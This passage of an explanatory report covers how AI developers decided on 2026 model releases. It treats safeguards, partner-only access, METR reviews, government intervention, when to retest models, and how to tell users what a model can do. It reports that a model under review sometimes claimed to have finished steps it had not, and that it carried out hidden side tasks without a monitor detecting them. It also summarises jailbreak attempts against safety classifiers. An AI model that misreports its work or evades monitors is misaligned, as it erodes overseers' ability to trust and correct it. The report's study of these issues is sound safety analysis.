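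The developer then has to base its estimate on other evidence. It shouldn't reuse the 10% from its previous model, because a more capable model is more likely to be dangerous even if both get the same score.

Anthropic has had to release models when its tests of their ability to do AI research could not rule out serious harm. It built these automated tests to show that a model could not do the work of its researchers. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 made a piece of code run 431 times as fast, and Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. According to Anthropic, all its recent models pass the thresholds on every test except a compiler task, on which Mythos 5 scored 85.3% against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic no longer relies on these tests to decide whether a model is too capable.

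For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on trends and its staff's experience instead. Its policy set the threshold at two years of progress compressed into one. Anthropic's capability index showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, a range that included the threshold, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the acceleration to human research, but it could not publish the details. In the system card, it concluded that the model was below the threshold, though "with less confidence than for any prior model".

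### Comparing the costs

To compare the responses, suppose again that the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and count the full benefit of an open release as 1. The table shows the expected loss from each response if a dangerous model, released without protection, would do harm worth 20 or 200 times that benefit. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Response | Benefit lost | Harm prevented | Expected loss, harm = 20 | Expected loss, harm = 200 |
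|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release openly | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| Refuse risky requests | 5% | 90% | 0.25 | 2.05 |
| Let a weaker model answer risky requests | 3% | 88% | 0.27 | 2.43 |
| Give access only to vetted partners | 80% | 98% | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Delay, then release with better safeguards | 25% | 99% | 0.27 | 0.45 |

If the harm is worth 20, an immediate release with safeguards does about as well as a delay and much better than restricting access. If it is worth 200, restricting access beats an immediate release, and a delay is better still. The delay helps only because the developer uses it to improve the safeguards, and waiting alone would lose some of the benefit.

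The result also depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If refusals prevented only half the harm, the loss in the first case would rise from 0.25 to 1.05, and restricting access would be better. A developer therefore learns more from attacking its own safeguards than from running another saturated capability test.

The table doesn't show who bears the losses. When a developer restricts a model, most of the lost benefit would have gone to the developer and its customers, while an open release could harm people who never used the model.

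### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Claude model, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could not clearly do so for Opus 4, so it treated the model as if it had the ability.

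Anthropic used classifiers, models trained to recognise particular kinds of content, to check Claude Opus 4's conversations in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also made the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, harder to steal. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these extra protections. Anthropic could relax the protections on Opus 4 if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

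OpenAI reasoned the same way about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level in cybersecurity, one below "Critical", but it couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as "High". It added monitoring and offered verified security professionals wider access.

When the subject is narrow, this kind of precaution usually affects few users. Most people never ask about nerve agents, for example. A developer can also remove an unnecessary filter much more easily than it can undo an attack. One drawback is that the public may learn less about what the model can do. Anthropic says that once it has the safeguards needed to keep a risk low, it may go into less detail about whether a model crossed the threshold.

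Anthropic went further with Mythos 5. Its policy sets a threshold for models that could help create new biological weapons far worse than past ones, and it added safeguards against this danger even though it thought the model fell just short of the threshold. The evidence was mixed. In one exercise, three specialists in plant disease or related fields and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice against an engineered disease. Two of the pairs with general microbiologists beat all three pairs with specialists, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

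Two general teams would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all six teams had been equally good. The result therefore doesn't show that the general teams were better, but it is consistent with the worrying possibility that Mythos 5 made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

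The threshold had also changed. In April, it covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make such weapons. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, the threshold covered only models that could replace scarce, world-class experts. Anthropic had a reason to change it, since a threshold that nearly every model crosses is as uninformative as a saturated test. But Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model would have met the old threshold. When a developer can change its own thresholds, outsiders need to know what safeguards it applies as well as which thresholds a model has crossed.

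### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, only for cybersecurity work, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic did not block dangerous requests from these partners, because defenders often need to do what an attacker would do, such as building a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Instead, it monitored their activity for several kinds of potential misuse. The main protection was choosing users carefully, which is practical for a small group but not for millions of customers. Anthropic also urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

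Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from general release. The decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the system card. In its assessment under that policy, Anthropic considered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not ordinary hacking, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The most consequential release decision was therefore voluntary, so Anthropic could make it without waiting for the model to reach a threshold, but could also have reversed it without breaking the policy.

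The 24-hour review in February was part of an earlier, internal stage of the release. Reviewers tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure. They also found that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had not, and that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without a monitor detecting them. Research leaders considered these findings before allowing wider use.

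Anthropic's one-day review missed the model's worst behaviour, which appeared only in later use. Anthropic attributes this to a lack of long sessions and varied situations, and to a deadline that led staff to concentrate on blatant failures. It wants to rehearse future reviews on earlier versions of a model and run more tests in the software its staff use. A one-day review can stop a model that misbehaves openly, but developers still need to monitor the model once people start using it.

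### A weaker model for risky requests

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, was open to the public, but classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead, and the user sees a notice. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) attributes this arrangement to the fear that unrestricted access to the full model could make advanced cyberattacks or biological weapons easier.

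Cybersecurity screening has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal signals in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether to block the request.

Falling back to a weaker model reduces risk only if that model is much less dangerous. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so the fallback removes most of this ability. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Fable 5 may therefore do part of the work before the classifiers stop it.

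Anthropic and outside testers then tried to get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. An automated attacker, which could back up and try again whenever it hit a block, completed 5% of a set of hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. Human attackers had mixed results:

- In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two ways to complete particular tasks and no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks most or all dangerous requests.
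- A company called Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.
- AISI got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row, but it could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. AISI was still testing when the model came out.

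The contest involved about 1,000 hours of work. A hundred attackers could match that in ten hours each, and they might have advantages the contestants lacked, such as automated access to the model. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top specialists, but did not expect them to be unbreakable. It planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak, so the protection depends partly on detecting jailbreaks quickly.

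Classifiers and partner-only access do not prevent misuse of a model whose weights have been stolen, because the thief can run it without the classifiers or an account. Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a highly capable state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

The safeguards also affect legitimate users. Anthropic made them strict so that it could launch sooner. According to CMOtech UK, the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely between users. Someone writing marketing copy may never encounter it, while a scientist may encounter it often, as Fable 5's refusals on Agents' Last Exam suggest. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse, as *Behold Mythos!* describes, which some customers will see as a loss of privacy.

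### The case against holding models back

Restricting a model deprives people of its benefits, including some that improve safety. A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maintainer. Glasswing gave organisations with important software a head start, but a volunteer who maintains a small library might have needed the help more. Anthropic could argue that fixing widely used software protects everyone who uses it, including people without access to the model. This argument is weaker for scientists, who can't benefit from a partner's work in the same way. For them, Anthropic is setting up a programme that gives vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities.

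Limited access also gives the developer a lot of power, because the developer chooses which organisations get the best tools first. Published criteria and an appeals process would make the choice fairer, but vetting takes time and will still favour organisations that can prove who they are and what they do.

Another objection is that calling a product too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Anthropic benefited from the attention, but that doesn't make its claim false. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence supports the claim about the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though it supports the claim about finding them less clearly. Holding the model back also cost Anthropic sales, though it may have lacked the computing power to serve many customers anyway. Independent testing is a better way to check the claim than guessing at the company's motives.

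A restriction is also less useful if competitors sell something similar. Judging by Epoch AI's central estimates for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5, holding Mythos Preview back gave defenders roughly four months before models of the same strength became common, although the real lead could be much smaller. Four months is enough to fix many flaws, but only if partners write the patches and users install them. This supports using a restriction to get specific work done rather than keeping it indefinitely.

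### What METR concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the overall risk of catastrophe from its models was low. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but sets out a formal argument only for misalignment. Anthropic bases that argument on its view that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

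In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

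If a model is judged safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that judgment may not hold for the next model. It also requires evidence that saturated tests no longer provide. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its June release, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR saw the model make poor choices on an open-ended research task and thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

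For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. Anthropic's information gave METR a broader view than its own tests could, but it also made the assessment depend more on Anthropic's honesty and on whether Anthropic knew what to look for.

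Reviewers' access and independence have varied. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and its feedback did not change their conclusions. METR had extensive internal data for a November review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

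In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Reviews like this can improve the reasoning behind a release, but in these cases the decision was still Anthropic's.

### The US government's part

In early June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That could allow much longer tests than METR's ten business days, and government specialists may know about threats that developers don't. The order created no licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the administration would have needed authority from an existing or new law to create one.

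Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government. Three days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A public service can't easily check every user's nationality, so such a ban can lead to a complete withdrawal. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

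Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees, but calls the government's intervention arbitrary because it came after the release and followed no clear rules. Transformer also reported the suspicion that the real cause was a feud over Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on evidence of danger, and other developers don't know what they would have to change.

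OpenAI was soon in a similar position to Anthropic. On 26 June, under pressure from the administration, it confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI accepted this as the best way to widen access later, but did not want it to become the long-term default. RANE warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

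The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly calls it voluntary "in name only". Neither organisation necessarily objects to government review itself. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains the basis of a workable system and that its main fault is not being mandatory. Mandatory rules would at least give developers published requirements and a decision they could challenge in court.

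The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. AISI got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours, but if the framework does prevent sharing, AISI could lose the chance to test new American models before release.

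## When should a model already in use be tested again?

Tests before release can cover only the ways of using a model that evaluators know at the time. People may find better ways to use it over the following months or years, so a release-day result can become too low even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Why a result goes out of date

Users find better prompts, and programmers build better scaffolds and connect the model to new tools. A better scaffold alone can raise a score by more than 30 points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Others may fine-tune the model if the developer allows it or publishes the weights.

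Cheaper computing is also a reason to retest a model, because attackers can afford more tries. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing an attack on each try. An attacker who can afford 50 tries has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If the price falls to a tenth, the same money buys 500 tries and the chance rises to about 39%.

Comparisons like the one on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a fixed model's scores can change, but not how quickly they usually rise after release. Few direct measurements of that rate exist. An evaluator could measure it by freezing a model and repeating the same test every three months with the best methods available at the time. The tasks would need to stay the same because new ones can change a model's result, as they did with METR's time horizons.

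An outdated result can also affect decisions about newer models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer argues that a new model is safe enough because it is no more capable than one already judged safe. If people have since learned how to make the older model perform better, the original judgment may no longer hold for either model.

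### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare because ten points on one may reflect much more progress than ten points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put them on a common scale by asking how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using a new technique, and would need compute C′ to reach that score without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

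For example, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so generating many answers and choosing among them improved results more than a roughly 26-fold increase in training compute did.

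Sometimes the researchers had to interpolate. On another mathematics test, about 200 times as much training compute raised the score from 52% to 72%, while a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8 points. If every point requires the same percentage increase in compute, the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing per answer, compared with before |
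|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on several benchmarks | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
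| Choosing among 100 answers with a verifier | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques in the study had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. 1% of that would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, so far more people can afford to improve a model than to train one.

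The estimates are rough and describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took the data from other papers, whose authors may have chosen tests that favoured their techniques. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. One estimate was 1.2 million, and the researchers considered some of their figures implausibly high. The measure has no meaning for tasks that a model can't do without tools.

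Gains from several techniques probably don't multiply either, so two techniques with a gain of 5 each may give much less than 25 together. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, which may leave less for others to add. The study therefore gives reason to expect some improvement after release, but it is a poor guide to how much a 2026 model will improve.

### What should trigger a new test?

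A fixed schedule is the easiest rule for outsiders to check, and it catches slow improvement that no single event would reveal. But with a test every six months, a technique that appears at a random time goes untested for three months on average.

Developers have also used training compute to decide when to retest a model. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better training methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A compute rule works well during training but misses most later changes, because new prompts and scaffolds use no training compute and fine-tuning often uses very little.

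A natural time to retest a model is before the developer launches a new tool or product, because the developer knows about the launch in advance and can delay it. But this covers only what the developer builds, and a customer may connect the same model to laboratory equipment without telling anyone.

A jump in a capability index is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test a new model than for noticing that an old one has improved. An old model's score can't change until someone reruns the benchmarks. Even then, an index that averages many subjects may barely move if the model has improved only at something narrow and dangerous.

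Incidents reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but by the time one occurs, the harm may already be done. A dangerous ability that nobody has used yet will also cause no incident. Even when there are warning signs, someone has to act on them, and before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let its evaluation continue despite early signs of trouble.

These rules work best together, with more expensive tests reserved for stronger signs that earlier results no longer hold. A developer can rerun automated tests every month for a few thousand dollars, but it can't run a new trial with hundreds of people that often. It could run such trials only when automated test scores change, a new tool changes what the model can do, or an incident contradicts earlier results.

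Repeated testing can change a developer's conclusion about a model. OpenAI first thought Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It concluded that Astra did after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. OpenAI reached this conclusion early enough that it could strengthen the safeguards before launch.

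### Safety margins

A developer can't test all the time, so it can set its alarm threshold below the level of capability it considers dangerous. The gap between the two is the safety margin, and it has to cover whatever people might learn to get out of the model before the next test.

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and that ten times as much training compute usually raises the score by 20 points. The next test is in six months, and the developer expects better methods to bring a compute-equivalent gain of 5 by then. The score would rise by

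20 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 14 points

Before allowing for chance, the alarm should therefore go off at 46%. A test of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so a model whose true score is 46% could easily score lower. To catch such a model 95% of the time, the developer has to set the alarm another 8 points lower, at 38%. If it expected a gain of 20 instead of 5, it would have to set the alarm at about 26%.

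The drawback is that the developer will restrict some models that would never have become dangerous. If nearly every harmless model already scores above 38%, the alarm gives the developer very little information, as a saturated test does.

Anthropic's 2023 policy built in a safety margin by setting a low threshold. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks, so a model with an average success rate of only 5% could reach it.

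A model can cross an early threshold before it becomes dangerous, so METR could judge the risk from Anthropic's mid-2026 models to be low while suspecting that they had crossed one. A developer can also use a smaller margin if it monitors how people use the model and can quickly restrict risky uses.

### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines fixed dates with a rule for large jumps in capability. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

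Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the public can use, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe its evidence and safeguards for each model, and explain whether its earlier decisions to use riskier models internally still look reasonable. But the rules don't require it to rerun old evaluations, so it could update its reasoning about a year-old model using only measurements from when the model was new.

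Two further rules apply between reports:

- If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model.
- If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

The policy gives no number for "significantly", so Anthropic decides what counts. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 and applied the first rule to it, even though only selected partners could use the model. For an internal model, the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which may be long after staff started using the model. Neither rule is designed for an old public model that improves because someone has written a better scaffold,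 so the improvement would normally not be covered until the next Risk Report.

Anthropic must also get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research and the report's public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

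It is unclear whether this duty now applies. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, puts that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The statements are compatible, but the duty depends on a particular model crossing the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that it doesn't yet need an outside review, although METR has already reviewed parts of the August report.

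The thresholds can change as well, as the one for new biological weapons did. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its August report also lists an updated threshold for automated research. Anyone comparing two reports has to check whether the model or the threshold has changed.

### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI promises to keep up with new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but sets no dates. The framework requires a new assessment when a significant change, such as a major feature, access to fine-tuning or the release of the weights, makes the old one inapplicable. It also requires one when a minor update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. An internal safety group decides unclear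 cases.

That version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising it and had introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties in the European Union and California. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk report it prepares under EU rules. It doesn't consider an update necessary if:

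- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one,
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The first exception is circular unless OpenAI tests the model, because it may not otherwise know whether the capabilities have changed. OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed, and these could detect such a change in capabilities. The second exception saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but customers may keep using the old model for months.

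OpenAI also takes safety margins into account under this framework but doesn't publish their size. The legal document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### What the law adds

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, and regulators then presume that they comply with the Act.

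The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". In practice, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter tests at suitable trigger points and a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They then monitor the model and repeat the full assessment before updating their report on it. This comes closer to a duty to retest than anything in Anthropic's policy, but developers still have considerable freedom to decide when an update is necessary.

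Incidents have firmer deadlines. Another law firm, BCLP, lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) describes a timetable under which regulators could enforce the rules for new models from August 2026, but for existing models only from August 2027.

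US states have concentrated on published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from 1 January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

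An audit can check whether a developer followed its own rules without measuring what its models can do. Anthropic's policy includes such a review about once a year, by an outside party that looks at procedure rather than outcomes. OpenAI reviews its legal framework at least every 12 months, which is different from retesting its models.

### Models with public weights

If a hosted model does badly in a new safety test, its developer can add filters, remove a tool or withdraw the model. None of this works once the weights have been published or stolen, because other people have copies. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and they don't have to report what they discover.

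The developer therefore has to set the whole safety margin before release. In the hacking example, the margin only had to cover six months. If the developer expects a compute-equivalent gain of 100 over the years people will use the model, the score could rise by 40 points, and the alarm would have to be set at 20% even before allowing for measurement error. The figure of 100 would be a guess, since nobody can test a model with techniques that don't exist yet.

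Before a release, evaluators can at least try what others will be able to do with the model on the first day. OpenAI says its tests should include fine-tuning if it is going to release the weights. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when to test can depend on whether the developer could reverse the release.

Later tests of an open model can still warn defenders and help the developer decide whether to publish the next model's weights. Outsiders can run these tests without anyone's permission, so they may notice an improvement sooner than they would in a closed model. A developer could also offer a hosted version first, let vetted outsiders fine-tune it for several months, and publish the weights only if those testers find little that the original tests missed. This would give the developer some evidence for the size of its margin, though a few months of work by selected testers can't show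 everything the public might achieve over several years.

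## How should users be told what a new model can and cannot do?

A developer should tell users what a new model can do that earlier models couldn't, where it still fails, what has changed in behaviour they rely on, and how sure the developer is of each. Launch announcements tend to focus on new abilities, which help sell the product. But users who hear only about those may trust the model with work it gets wrong, or find that their old instructions no longer work.

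### Who needs to know what

Different groups need different details:

| Audience | New abilities | Remaining failures | Changed behaviour | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Examples of tasks worth trying | Which answers to check before acting on them | Differences in tone, and when an old model will go | Whether anyone has tested uses like theirs |
| Software developers | Longer tasks, new tools and their cost | How a failure looks to a program | Settings and prompts that no longer work | Test conditions, so that they can repeat a result |
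| Organisations | Work they could hand over | Error rates when the model repeats a task many times | Retirement dates and new data rules | Margins of error and the date of the last test |
| Third parties | What strangers could do to their systems, and at what cost | Which steps still need a person | When the public will get access | How soon the ability may become cheaper |

Third parties are people who don't use the model but have to deal with what it does, such as app store staff or open-source maintainers.

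When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote a separate guide for developers, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The guide tells them to plan for refusals, retries of refused requests on another Claude model, and new billing rules. When Fable 5 refuses a request, the API (the interface through which programs use the model) returns a success code and marks the refusal inside the response. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake a refusal for a finished answer. Developers also can't turn off the model's reasoning, which may matter for an app that needs quick replies. Few ordinary users need this information, but a company that misses it could break its product.

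### The capability overhang

People may also get little from a model because they don't know what it can do. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) named this problem the capability overhang, which it defines as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them.

OpenAI estimated the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. They used almost three times as many per message, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the typical Plus user.

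Many active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, had never tried some of its main features: 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

OpenAI wants governments and companies to close the gap through training and wider access. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the 19% may have jobs with no data to analyse, and points out that OpenAI would benefit from increased use. Benedict Evans, an analyst quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need.

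Comparing power users with typical users can't show whether typical users know what ChatGPT can do. Some people would use it far more than others even if everyone knew exactly what it could do, because their work differs. Reasoning tokens also measure how much reasoning the model does rather than how much the user benefits. Someone who solves a problem with one short question may gain more than someone who spends all afternoon on a bad answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is an imperfect proxy and doesn't capture the most its tools can do.

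OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This doesn't show that the features caused the savings, because people whose jobs suit AI may both use more features and save more time. The savings are also self-reported, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

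To separate these explanations, a company could pick employees who have never used data analysis, teach a random half to use it on their own work, and check three months later. If most of those taught had tried it and stopped, they probably didn't need it or didn't find it good enough. If they still used it and finished comparable work faster than the other half, they had been missing something useful.

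OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, defines the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. A developer could close a gap in usage by getting people to use more features, even if they gained nothing from them. Release notes should therefore describe tasks and results instead of urging people to use the model more.

### Why people misjudge a model

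OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, thinks workers give AI tasks that are either too small, such as simple searches, or far too big, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). One reason may be that people judge a model as they would a person. A colleague who can solve a hard physics problem can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph, but a language model that can solve the same problem may not be able to.

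In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes people's expectations about whether it will get a different question right. They collected about 19,000 examples of this across 79 tasks from two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench. People generalised in consistent ways that software could learn to predict.

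The researchers then checked how well language models matched these expectations. More capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes were costly.

Suppose a team has 100 tasks. A weak model can do about half of them, and its failures are obvious, so the team gives it only 50 and it gets 48 right. A stronger model can do 80. It impresses the team by solving a difficult problem, so the team gives it all 100 and it gets 20 wrong. If each right answer adds 1 point and each mistake subtracts 1, the weak model scores 46 and the strong one 60. If each mistake subtracts 5, the weak model scores 38 and the strong one −20.

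The problem probably remains, because models that solve research problems in physics still misread simple pictures. The models in the study are now old, and people have had more than two years to learn what to expect, but as models improve they also fail less often, which gives people fewer chances to learn where they fail.

A developer could use the same approach to test a release note before publishing it. The developer would show people a few of the model's answers, give a random half of them the note too, and ask everyone which new tasks the model will get right. The test should count tasks that people wrongly avoid as well as tasks on which they trust the model too much. Otherwise, a note full of warnings would look successful just because it discouraged people from using the model.

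### When a model doesn't know the answer

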